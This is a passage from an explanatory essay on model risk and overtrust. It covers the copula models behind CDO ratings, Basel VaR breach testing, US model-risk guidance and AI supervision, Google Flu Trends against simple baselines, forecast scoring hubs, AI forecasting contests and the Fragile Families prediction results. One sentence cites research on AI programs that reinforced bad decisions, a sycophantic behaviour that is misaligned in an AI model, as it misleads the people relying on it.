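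| 0.5 | 2.0% | 16.6% |

Within each column, the average loss on the whole pool stays the same. But in the first column, the senior tranche's chance of a loss rises from 1 in 28,000 to about 1 in 50 solely because the assumed correlation changes. A mistake about the default probability can do even more damage. At a correlation of 0.3, raising that probability from 2% to 10% makes a loss on the senior tranche about 21 times as likely.

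### The top-rated mortgage securities

Rating agencies used models of this family to decide which tranches deserved AAA, their highest rating. The CDOs that did the most harm in the crisis contained mortgage securities instead of corporate debt. Issuers bundled subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit, into securities with their own tranches. They then bought mezzanine tranches, often rated BBB, from many of these securities and bundled them into a CDO, much of which the agencies rated AAA.

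In *A device for being able to book P&L*, a companion paper on how banks used the copula, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) describe how the agencies split this work. One group rated the mortgage securities, and another rated the CDO with much the same method it used for corporate debt. The second group had little data on how mortgage securities default together, so it relied largely on judgment. In 2001, Standard & Poor's chose a correlation of 0.3 for securities from the same sector, as it did for companies in the same industry. The estimates of default risk were also fragile, because records on subprime mortgage securities went back only to the 1990s and covered one fairly mild recession and almost continuously rising house prices.

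There was good reason to expect a much higher correlation. Pooling thousands of mortgages averages out individual misfortunes such as illness or divorce, so most of the remaining risk is common to all the pools. The main one is a national fall in house prices, which would hit the mezzanine tranches of many pools at about the same time.

According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Standard & Poor's estimated that an AAA-rated CDO had a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. By its own later figures, about 28% defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

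Downgraded securities do not always default, however, and the AAA tranches backed directly by home loans did far better than those of the CDOs. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), by the economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, found that such tranches had lost 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. *Collateral Damage* (2011), by Larry Cordell, Yilin Huang and Meredith Williams, estimated that write-downs on CDOs built from mortgage and other asset-backed securities would reach 65% of the original value across all tranches. The rating agencies' forecasts were worst for the CDOs, where the agencies knew least about how the underlying assets would default together.

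Investors and regulators had little reason to notice the difference, because the two layers carried the same label. For a time, they treated good corporate debt and the top slices of a CDO made from mezzanine mortgage securities as equally low in risk, which the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes as a category error. Citigroup lost $34 billion on CDOs of this kind, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

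### Why banks used the formula

The best-known explanation is that bankers believed the formula. *Recipe for Disaster*, a 2009 *Wired* article by the journalist Felix Salmon, argues that the formula was so entrenched and made people so much money that they largely ignored warnings about its limits. Some bankers described their own industry this way. After a sudden market upset in 2005, one told the *Financial Times* that "people thought the models were almost infallible".

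MacKenzie and Spears, by contrast, found evidence that modellers themselves doubted the Gaussian copula before the crisis. They interviewed 114 people in the credit markets, including 29 modellers. Anyone interviewed after the crisis had a reason to claim early doubts, so the most useful evidence comes from the eight modellers they interviewed before the summer of 2007. Five of the eight gave an opinion of the copula. Four were critical, including three who had helped to develop it. The fifth, a junior modeller, defended it but admitted that it underestimated extreme events.

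The main flaw was visible in everyday work. A pool of debts should have one level of correlation, but to match market prices, traders had to enter a different one for each tranche of the same pool. In May 2005, after Standard & Poor's cut General Motors and Ford to junk, on some days no correlation would reproduce the prices of some tranches. Banks kept using the model. This happened again, more often, after 2007, and modellers responded by changing the assumption that creditors always recover 40% of what they are owed.

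Bonuses were one reason banks kept using the Gaussian copula, a model that many modellers disliked. A CDO deal might last ten years, and few traders expected to stay that long, so they wanted the bank to count the whole expected profit on the first day and pay a bonus on it. If a trader sold a deal for 100 and the model valued it at 95, the bank could book the difference as profit at once. One modeller said a model's most important role was as "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss). After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, auditors wanted proof that the inputs to such valuations were observable. The correlation between future defaults can't be observed directly, but modellers could run the Gaussian copula backwards from market prices to find the correlation that would produce them. Auditors accepted the result as observed, partly because the whole market used the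 same model.

Traders at different banks also used these implied correlations to communicate when they negotiated complicated deals. Risk controllers used the standard model to decide whether a trader had properly hedged a position by offsetting its risks with other trades. Each month a service called Totem sent banks a list of hypothetical CDOs to price and then showed them how their prices compared with everyone else's. An unusual price could worry the accountants even if it was right. One modeller explained in late 2007 that a better model might lose money for years, because its hedges would look wrong as long as other traders set prices with the old one. J.P. Morgan had developed the version that became standard, but adopted it internally only a year later, because everyone else had.

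Neither explanation fits everybody. The derivatives desks where the sceptical modellers worked had large losses, but not large enough to destroy a bank. The catastrophic losses were on mortgage CDOs, which other departments often handled and which had received much less analysis. MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed these CDOs which correlation model it had used, and got a blank stare. The firm had no model of its own and relied on the rating agencies. It overtrusted the ratings, even if nobody there had an opinion about the formula behind them. Others understood the ratings well enough to exploit them. Two interviewees had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still give a CDO a large enough AAA tranche, and such securities are usually the riskiest. The interviews include only five opinions from before the crisis, too few to show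 how common each attitude was.

The explanations lead to different remedies. If bankers believed the formula, a supervisor could require training, a published record of the model's errors, and results showing how much the answer changes with the correlation. Modellers who already knew about the flaws would have learned little from these measures, so a bank would have to change their incentive to use the standard model, for example by paying bonuses as a deal earned its money over ten years. Accountants and risk controllers would also have to be willing to consider a model that competitors did not use.

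People who exploit a rating pose a different problem, because their choices make the model less accurate. A pool that someone picks because it barely passes the test is likely to be worse than the average pool that passes. A rating agency can look for signs of such selection, and a government can reduce the incentive to exploit ratings by basing fewer rules on them. The US Congress took this second approach in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations.

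### Counting breaches

For the trading losses that VaR covers, supervisors have a direct test. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, introduced it in 1996:

1. Each day, the bank calculates its 99% VaR for the next trading day.
2. It compares that figure with the day's actual result. A loss larger than the VaR is a breach.
3. It counts the breaches over 250 trading days, or about a year. A correct model should produce 2.5 on average.
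4. Zero to four breaches put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

Under the original rules, a bank needed capital of roughly three times its average VaR. In the yellow zone, supervisors could raise that multiple by 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the number of breaches, and in the red zone it rose by 1. A bank in the yellow zone could try to show that its breaches were bad luck, but supervisors normally presumed that a model in the red zone was faulty.

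Some correct models will fail and some bad ones will pass. If breaches on different days are independent, the chance of exactly k breaches is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250, multiplied by pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where p is the chance of a breach on any one day. Adding up the chances for each zone gives:

| Share of days the VaR really covers | Average breaches | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
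| 99% (a correct model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | less than 0.1% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

A correct model therefore has about an 11% chance of leaving the green zone in a given year. A model with a true coverage of 97%, which has three times as many breaches as it should, has about a 13% chance of staying in the green zone. The test is weaker against smaller errors. If losses exceed the VaR twice as often as they should, the model stays green 44% of the time. Supervisors could lower the green limit to catch more of these models, but they would also penalise more correct ones. They could also count breaches over several years, but by then the bank may hold different assets and use a different model.

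Even an accurate count of VaR breaches ignores their size. A bank with a VaR of $10 million gets the same green result whether it loses $11 million or $500 million on each of four days. The count also ignores timing. Four breaches in one week suggest the model reacts too slowly when markets become turbulent, but they score the same as four spread over the year. The Basel Committee's 2019 standard partly addresses the first problem by basing capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, but supervisors still test models by counting VaR breaches.

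The test also needs many outcomes. A trading desk produces 250 a year, but a five-year default forecast takes five years to produce one, and loans made in the same period are exposed to the same economy, so their outcomes are not independent. A rating agency would need experience of enough housing crashes to test its AAA ratings this way, and the securities would have ceased to exist long before then. Someone therefore has to examine the assumptions behind such a model before the outcomes are known.

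### Guidance on model risk

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing model risk, the danger of losses from decisions based on wrong or misused models. Bankers know the guidance by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. A bank was supposed to keep an inventory of all its models, with their purposes and limits. People who had not built a model and did not depend on its results were to validate it by examining its theory and data, monitoring it in use and comparing its output with actual outcomes. If they found a weakness, the bank could limit what staff used the model for, or how much business depended on it.

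The central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who know enough to find a model's faults, are independent enough to report them and have enough standing in the bank to get them corrected. The modellers MacKenzie and Spears interviewed had the knowledge but lacked the independence and standing. They worked for the traders whose profits depended on the model, and they could not make accountants or other banks accept a different one.

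J.P. Morgan's loss of about $6.2 billion on one portfolio in 2012 showed that a bank's validators can miss serious faults in a risk model. In January of that year, the London operation that ran the portfolio exceeded its VaR limit. The bank then switched to a new VaR model, which its internal reviewers had approved. The new model cut the operation's VaR from $132 million to $66 million, according to a US Senate investigation. The bank's own inquiry later found that staff had to copy data between spreadsheets by hand, and that one calculation divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller.

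On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the shorter *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The agencies kept effective challenge, validation, inventories and the warning that a sound model can be dangerous if people misuse it. They also advise banks to consider the combined risk of several models that share assumptions or data, which is relevant to any market where everyone uses the same formula.

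Other parts became looser. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers only complex quantitative methods, not simple spreadsheet arithmetic or software that follows fixed rules without a statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The 2011 guidance called for reviewing each model at least once a year, while the new text lets the timing vary. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete if it tells the people concerned about the limitations and considers extra controls. The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management.

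The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, because the agencies consider both new and quickly changing. It still covers other kinds of AI. Banks are to choose suitable controls for the two excluded kinds through their general risk management. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin published the same day as the guidance, the OCC said that the three supervisors planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including both excluded kinds.

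On 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. Following a recent executive order, it calls AI "super intelligence". Examiners are to judge a system by what could happen if it fails, rather than by how advanced it is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. This test is better than the one in the April guidance, which excludes many simple systems because of how they work, regardless of what they can do.

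The framework sets no new requirements for banks, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The framework distinguishes a person "in the loop", who reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, from a person "on the loop", who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The OCC prepared the framework with AI assistance and noted that a human had reviewed, edited and approved the text.

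### Staff who miss AI errors

*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reported in June that bank leaders are starting to worry that such reviewers will get bored and overlook the mistakes of AI models that are usually right, which is the complacency Parasuraman and Manzey described. Managers may also rely too much on AI. In American Banker's *Experts warn banks about the dangers of overreliance on AI*, Trevor Barran, who runs a company that connects businesses with lenders, recalled executives explaining a decision with "the LLM [large language model] said I should do this". *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'* (Campbell, 2026) described research in which AI programs reinforced bad decisions and reduced diversity of thought, a risk for a bank that counts on its directors to disagree.

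By June 2026, examiners had also begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have had a shared set of questions and risk tiers since September.

Suppose an AI system prepares 1,000 loan files and makes a serious mistake in 20. In Skitka's experiment, students with the monitoring aid missed 41% of unannounced events. If the bank's reviewers miss mistakes at the same rate, about eight bad files will pass, and the bank's records will still show that a person approved all 1,000. A bank cannot learn its own miss rate from concern and anecdotes, but it could measure it by planting files with known errors among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security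 services already do something similar by inserting images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays that screeners check.

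## Google Flu Trends and the scoring of forecasts

From 2008 to 2015, Google ran Google Flu Trends, a service that used people's searches to estimate how much flu was going around. Official figures followed within about two weeks, so anyone could soon see how far off an estimate had been, while buyers of a mortgage CDO had to wait years to find out how wrong their estimates were. Researchers used the service's long record of errors to test simpler methods.

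Google Flu Trends appeared in November 2008, at a time of great confidence in large datasets. That June, Chris Anderson, the editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, had argued in *The End of Theory* (2008) that enough data would make scientific theory unnecessary. Companies like Google, he wrote, "don't have to settle for models at all". He used "model" to mean a theory of how something works. Scientists had needed theories because a correlation may be a coincidence, but Anderson argued that correlation would be sufficient with enough data. CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008), a prompt reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, called the essay "a new low point" for the magazine. Google Flu Trends came close to testing Anderson's idea, because its designers let a computer pick the search terms without giving it any information about influenza.

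### Choosing from 50 million search terms

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports from doctors on the share of visits that involve influenza-like illness, roughly a fever with a cough or sore throat. It publishes them one to two weeks later. Google wanted to estimate the same share with a delay of about a day. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how they did it:

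1. They counted how often people in each state entered each of the 50 million most common searches, week by week from 2003 to 2008, and divided each count by all searches made there that week.
2. They tested every search separately against the CDC's figures for 128 weeks in each of nine regions. This took 450 million small models.
3. They ranked the searches by how well they matched across the regions, and tried adding together different numbers of the best ones. The top 45 gave the best fit.
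4. They fitted a single equation for all nine regions.

The equation was logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q), where P is the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that use one of the 45 terms, and β₀ and β₁ are constants estimated from the data. The logit of a share x is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x).

Rajan Patel, one of the Google researchers, said in the New York Academy of Sciences' *Epidemiologists Tackle Influenza with Data* that the team might have missed useful search terms if they had guessed which ones to use. All 45 terms in the model concerned flu or related illnesses, remedies and symptoms. On 42 later weeks that the team had set aside, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

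Searches about high school basketball appeared further down the ranking, and the 81st term was "oscar nominations". Of the 55 terms just below the cut-off, 19 had nothing to do with flu. Such matches are hard to avoid when a computer screens so many terms against so few weeks of data. If all 50 million terms had varied at random, the best-matching term would still have had a correlation of about 0.46 with the flu figures over 128 independent weeks. The correlation would have reached about 0.91 with 20 independent observations and about 0.99 with ten. The actual 128 weeks contained much less information than 128 independent observations, because flu rises and falls gradually and the weeks covered only four winters.

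Ginsberg and colleagues partly guarded against this by requiring a term to match in all nine regions. That removes many accidental matches, but not terms that become popular everywhere each winter. The 42 test weeks could not expose the problem because they contained one more ordinary winter.

### The missed pandemic and the years of overestimates

In spring 2009 a new influenza virus, swine flu, began to spread in the United States, and Google's estimates for the summer were too low. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) blame the training data, in which flu was always high in winter and low in summer. Google responded by increasing the number of search terms to about 160.

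The revised version overestimated flu instead, in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. Its estimates exceeded the official level by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and at one point the following winter they were more than double the CDC's figure. An estimate that was too high one week was likely to be too high the next, and the size of the error changed with the time of year. Because these errors were regular, Google could have used the CDC's reports to correct much of them as it went along.

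The original correlation of 0.97 did little to rule out such errors. As Katsikopoulos and colleagues point out, predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15. A forecast can therefore correlate perfectly with outcomes while being wrong by the same large amount every week.

Google's preferred explanation was that alarming news reports had led healthy people to search for information about flu. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned before the service had been through a pandemic that this could happen, and that a recall of a popular cold remedy could also cause a false alarm. But news coverage does not easily explain two years of overestimates, particularly since the 2009 version had not made such errors during earlier flu scares.

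Changes to the search engine are a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google began to suggest additional searches, and in February 2012 it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes could increase flu-related searches without any increase in illness. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold rose and fell closely with the service's errors. This evidence is indirect, because Google never published the 45 terms and outsiders could not rerun the model. Still, it points to a general weakness of data that a company collects for another purpose. Google's engineers constantly changed the search engine to improve the product, and each change may have altered the relationship between searches and flu cases.

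Google revised the model again in 2013. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, which evaluated the model's performance the following winter, found continuing problems. Google updated the model again in 2014 and closed the service in 2015.

### A rule that repeats the latest official figure

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with about the simplest forecast possible, that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal the latest share the CDC has published. Over the whole life of the service, from March 2007 (including retrospective estimates) to August 2015, the simple forecast was off by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google Flu Trends by 0.38.

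That comparison is slightly unfair to Google, because the researchers gave the rule final CDC figures that nobody would have had at the time. The CDC revises its figures as late reports arrive. When the researchers repeated the test with the figures as first published, the rule, which can be applied without a computer, had an average error of 0.27 points, and Google had 0.42. A common measure of skill is one minus the ratio of the model's error to the baseline's. Here that is 1 − 0.42/0.27, or about −0.56, which means Google's average error was about 56% larger than the rule's.

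The rule also had a timing disadvantage that the averages do not reflect. The CDC published its report on Fridays, so someone using the rule on a Tuesday would have had to rely on an older figure, while Google updated its estimate daily. Yet even projections from official figures three weeks old were more accurate than Google's estimates.

The economist Jennifer Castle agrees that forecasters should test complex models against simple rules, but in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2021) she argues that what matters is how quickly a forecast adapts, not how simple it is. If the usual level of illness suddenly shifts, a model fitted to the old level repeats the same error until someone refits it. The latest-figure rule is wrong only once, because its next forecast uses the new level. But the rule always lags behind steady growth. If 2% of visits involve flu one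 week, 4% the next and 8% the week after, it predicts half the true figure every time. It also can't be used to compare policies, because it contains nothing that a policy could change.

Castle adds that search data can be useful, and a test on data up to 2013 supports this. Google Flu Trends alone had an average error of 0.486 points. A statistical model that used older CDC figures and the time of year had an error of 0.311. Adding Google's estimates to that model, and correcting for Google's recent errors, reduced the error to 0.232. People's searches therefore contained information that the official figures did not yet have, and using it cut the error by a quarter. Google's mistake was to leave out the CDC's recent figures, even though they were free and its own estimates were meant to predict the CDC's figures.

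### Did health officials rely on it?

A model can be inaccurate without anyone overtrusting it. The evaluations of Google Flu Trends compare its estimates with doctor visits, but do not link the service to any vaccine order, hospital staffing decision or public warning. Dell and Querubin, by contrast, could trace extra air strikes in Vietnam to a hamlet's grade.

The available evidence suggests that the CDC was cautious. During the 2007–08 season, Google sent its estimates to the agency's influenza division each week so that both could assess them. A CDC epidemiologist co-wrote the 2009 paper, which said the system was "not designed to be a replacement for traditional surveillance networks". The CDC continued to collect reports from doctors and laboratories throughout, and these reports showed that Google's figures were wrong. If the agency had closed its network in 2010 to save money, the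 overestimates might have gone unnoticed, and Google would have had no new CDC data with which to refit the model.

Overtrust is clearer among people who wrote about data. For years after 2009, researchers and business authors held up Google Flu Trends as a model of what large datasets could do, although a 2010 study had already found it hardly more accurate than a simple projection from the CDC's own reports. Their praise relied on one paper's test. They misjudged the evidence, which is less dangerous than acting on a wrong forecast.

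### Registering, scoring and combining forecasts

Public health agencies have since developed a better way to find out which models to trust. The CDC has run flu forecasting competitions, now called FluSight, since the 2013–14 season. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* (Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, 2015) presents forecasts made during that first season and compares its method with several simpler baselines on data from past years. In April 2020, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up a similar forecasting hub for COVID-19 with the CDC's support.

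Each week, teams from universities, companies and government upload their forecasts to a public archive before a deadline, all in the same format. A team cannot quietly change a forecast afterwards or publish only its successes. Each team submits a set of ranges rather than a single number, such as a range it thinks has an 80% chance of containing next week's hospital admissions. When the outcome is known, the hub scores all the forecasts along with a baseline, which is essentially the latest-figure rule with a range around it based on past week-to-week changes in the figures.

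For one 80% range, the score is the width of the range, plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. Here is an invented example for flu admissions in one state:

| Forecast | 80% range | Score if 1,200 people are admitted | Score if 1,450 are admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1,000 to 1,300 | 300 | 300 + 10 × 150 = 1,800 |
| Baseline | 700 to 1,500 | 800 | 800 |

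Suppose the teams make these same forecasts ten times. If 1,200 people are admitted eight times and 1,450 twice, the model averages 600 points, a quarter less than the baseline's 800. If admissions reach 1,450 four times instead, the model averages 900 and does worse than the baseline, even though its narrow range was right six times out of ten.

Because the multiplier is ten, forecasters can expect their best score when they report the range they actually believe. Raising the top of the range by one admission always adds one point to the penalty, but removes ten points whenever the outcome is higher still. This lowers the expected penalty as long as the forecaster believes the chance of a higher outcome is more than one in ten. The top of an 80% range should therefore sit where the forecaster sees a 10% chance of something higher, and the same reasoning sets the bottom. The hubs' full measure,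 the weighted interval score, averages this calculation over ranges of different widths and includes the error of the middle forecast.

Finally, the hub merges the submissions into an ensemble, usually by taking the median of the teams' figures at each point in the range, so that one wild forecast has little effect. Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, found that the ensemble was the most consistently accurate forecaster of deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. About a third of the 27 individual models failed to beat the baseline. For flu, Mathis and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, found that only six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season, while 12 of 18 did in the second. The ensemble ranked second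 in the first season and fifth in the second. An official who picked one model for its eminent authors or sophisticated method would have had a good chance of doing worse than by repeating last week's number.

Even the ensembles do poorly when an epidemic changes direction, which is when officials most need them. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez and colleagues (2024) found that ranges meant to contain the outcome 95% of the time did so less than half the time while the large waves were growing. During the pandemic the CDC stopped summarising the case forecasts on its website because too many outcomes fell outside the ranges, though it kept collecting the forecasts. It could do this without abandoning the forecasts of deaths because the hub kept separate records for cases and deaths.

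Weekly counts suit this method, as daily trading losses suit the Basel test of bank models, because there are many outcomes and they arrive soon. The counts are also totals for large populations. Ginsberg and colleagues noted that their correlations were meaningful only across large numbers of people. Predicting individual lives is a much harder problem.

### AI forecasters catch up with professionals

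AI systems now enter open forecasting contests on politics, business and world events, which also record predictions in advance. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Less than a month earlier, an AI system was leading but two people held second and third place, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, still calls such tournaments more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

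Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports a statistical tie for questions from May to August 2026 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking. Combining forecasts helped only when the forecasters were good. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

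A second test comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The institute gives its July 2026 result in the title of *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On this benchmark, answering 50% to every question scores 50, and always being certain and right scores 100. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports scores of 68.9 for the superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI system and 62.8 for ordinary people. Harford warns that the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later.

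The choice of baseline matters here as much as it did for flu. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Forecasters can see that price before they answer. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than the market price, and that none demonstrably beat it. Someone who wants a probability for an event with an active market can copy the price. An AI forecaster is more valuable on the many questions that have no market, such as whether a particular supplier will deliver on time.

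For those questions, an agency that ignores an AI system with a good record may have nothing better to use. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Without AI, the agency may therefore have no forecast when it has to decide, or may rely on a senior official's guess that nobody has ever scored. If the AI system would have done better, the refusal to use it is a case of algorithm aversion. Likewise, someone who gave up on search data because of Google's failures would have missed the improvement that came from combining it with official figures.

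The agency would still have to check that the system's record covers the kind of question it is asking. Alexander points out that contests mostly ask whether something will happen, and that much less is known about how well AI answers conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Officials usually need answers to conditional questions. A health department deciding whether to close schools wants to know how many people will need a hospital bed if it does and how many if it doesn't. It can register both forecasts in advance, but it will see only one of the outcomes. To judge the other forecast, it has to look at similar places that made the opposite choice.

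## Predicting people's lives and opinions

Judges, social workers, lenders and landlords make decisions about individuals, so they want to know whether a particular defendant will return to court or a particular tenant will pay the rent. Many of them now consult data-driven models. A flu forecast, by contrast, covers a whole state and doesn't have to identify which residents will fall ill. To find out how good predictions about individuals can be, researchers have held open contests in which many teams try to predict the same events in the same people's lives.

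### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known contest used data from a survey that has followed several thousand children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned the parents at the birth and again when the child was one, three, five, nine and 15. In later rounds they also questioned the children and their teachers, visited homes and gave the children psychological tests. By 2020 social scientists had published more than 750 articles based on the survey.

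Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, describe the contest, called the Fragile Families Challenge. Participants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. For half of the families they also received six outcomes at age 15:

- the child's school grades
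- the child's grit, or perseverance
- the household's material hardship, such as hunger or unpaid bills
- whether the family had faced eviction
- whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job
- whether the caregiver had taken part in job training

The teams had to predict the same outcomes for the other families, and the organisers kept some of the answers hidden until the contest closed. Over about five months in 2017, 160 teams sent in valid entries.

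The organisers reported each team's accuracy as R², which compares a model's errors with those of someone who gives every family the same average figure:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the actual outcome for family i, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction, and ȳ is the average outcome among the families used to build the model. The sums (Σ) cover only held-out families, whose outcomes the teams had not seen. A perfect model scores 1, one that predicts no better than ȳ scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

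Suppose four teenagers have grade averages of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0, and the average among earlier cases is 3.0. If someone predicts 3.0 for all four, the squared errors add up to 2.5. A model that predicts 2.90, 2.95, 3.05 and 3.10 correctly places each teenager above or below the average, but its squared errors still total 2.025, so its R² is 1 − 2.025/2.5 = 0.19. The best entry for grades in the Challenge also scored 0.19. With an R² of 0.19, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is only 10% smaller than it would be if someone who knew nothing about the child predicted the average.

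The best score for material hardship was 0.23, and the best scores for the other four outcomes were between 0.03 and 0.06. The organisers' baseline was a regression with four variables that an expert had picked. Three described the mother at the birth (race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this baseline, and many were less accurate. *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff* (2019) describes the methods of the team that won on three outcomes. The team combined several kinds of machine learning and did at most 20% better than the average figure.

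For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to what actually happened. Averaging the entries therefore improved the predictions only a little, although averaging works well for flu forecasts. All the teams tended to fail on the same families, such as those of children with unusually high or low grades. For eviction, job loss and job training, the large errors were on the families that experienced these events, including the evicted families that an agency trying to prevent evictions would want to identify.

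A model with a low R² can still be useful, particularly for predicting rare events. About 6% of the families used to build the models had faced eviction. Suppose a model accurately assigns a 24% risk of eviction to 100 families and a 4% risk to another 900. Its R² is only 0.06, but the 100 higher-risk families include 24 of the 60 who will face eviction. A charity that offers free legal advice could sensibly start with those 100, but a landlord who turned them all away would reject 76 families who would not have faced eviction. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* adds that R² scores are hard to compare across such events, because eviction was much rarer than job loss (21%) or job training (23%).

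### Hundreds more outcomes

The six outcomes may have been unusually hard to predict. To test this, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from household income to how many days a week the teenager ate breakfast. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, using data from birth to age nine.

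With that many models, some will do well by luck, so Cantrell and colleagues picked the best method using one part of the data and scored it on a separate part. On the five outcomes also used in the Challenge, the automated procedure scored about as well as the winning teams.

The median R² was 0.03, which means the typical error was about 1.5% smaller than it would be from predicting the average. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than the average. Cantrell and colleagues also compared each chosen model with a baseline regression that used only the variable most closely related to the outcome. The median gain in R² over this baseline was 0.01. The table lists some of the outcomes the models predicted best.

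| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the chosen model | R² of the one-variable baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Main caregiver married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Teenager's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Teenager's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Teenager's skin colour | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Caregiver has ever smoked regularly | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Asthma diagnosis | 0.46 | 0.45 |

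Most of these are lasting characteristics or conditions that change slowly, so most of the predictive accuracy comes from an earlier measurement. The same is true of height. The complex model predicted it far better than the baseline did, but the baseline's only variable was the child's sex. When the researchers added the child's height at age nine, the two-variable model matched the complex model's score of 0.62. A careless choice of baseline can account for much of a complex model's apparent advantage.

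Facts about parents were easier to predict than facts about teenagers, with a median R² of 0.11 compared with 0.02. Scales that combine several questions were easier to predict than other outcomes (0.06 compared with 0.02), probably because the random effects of wording and mood on individual answers partly cancel out. Both differences were small compared with the variation within each group.

These results come from 2,121 families, half of those available. Cantrell and colleagues held back the other half to check the results after peer review. They also left out several newer methods, including tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on many different tables of data so that they can handle a new table with little adjustment. Other omitted methods apply the techniques behind language models to the sequence of events in a person's life. Cantrell and colleagues leave open whether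 these newer methods would do better.

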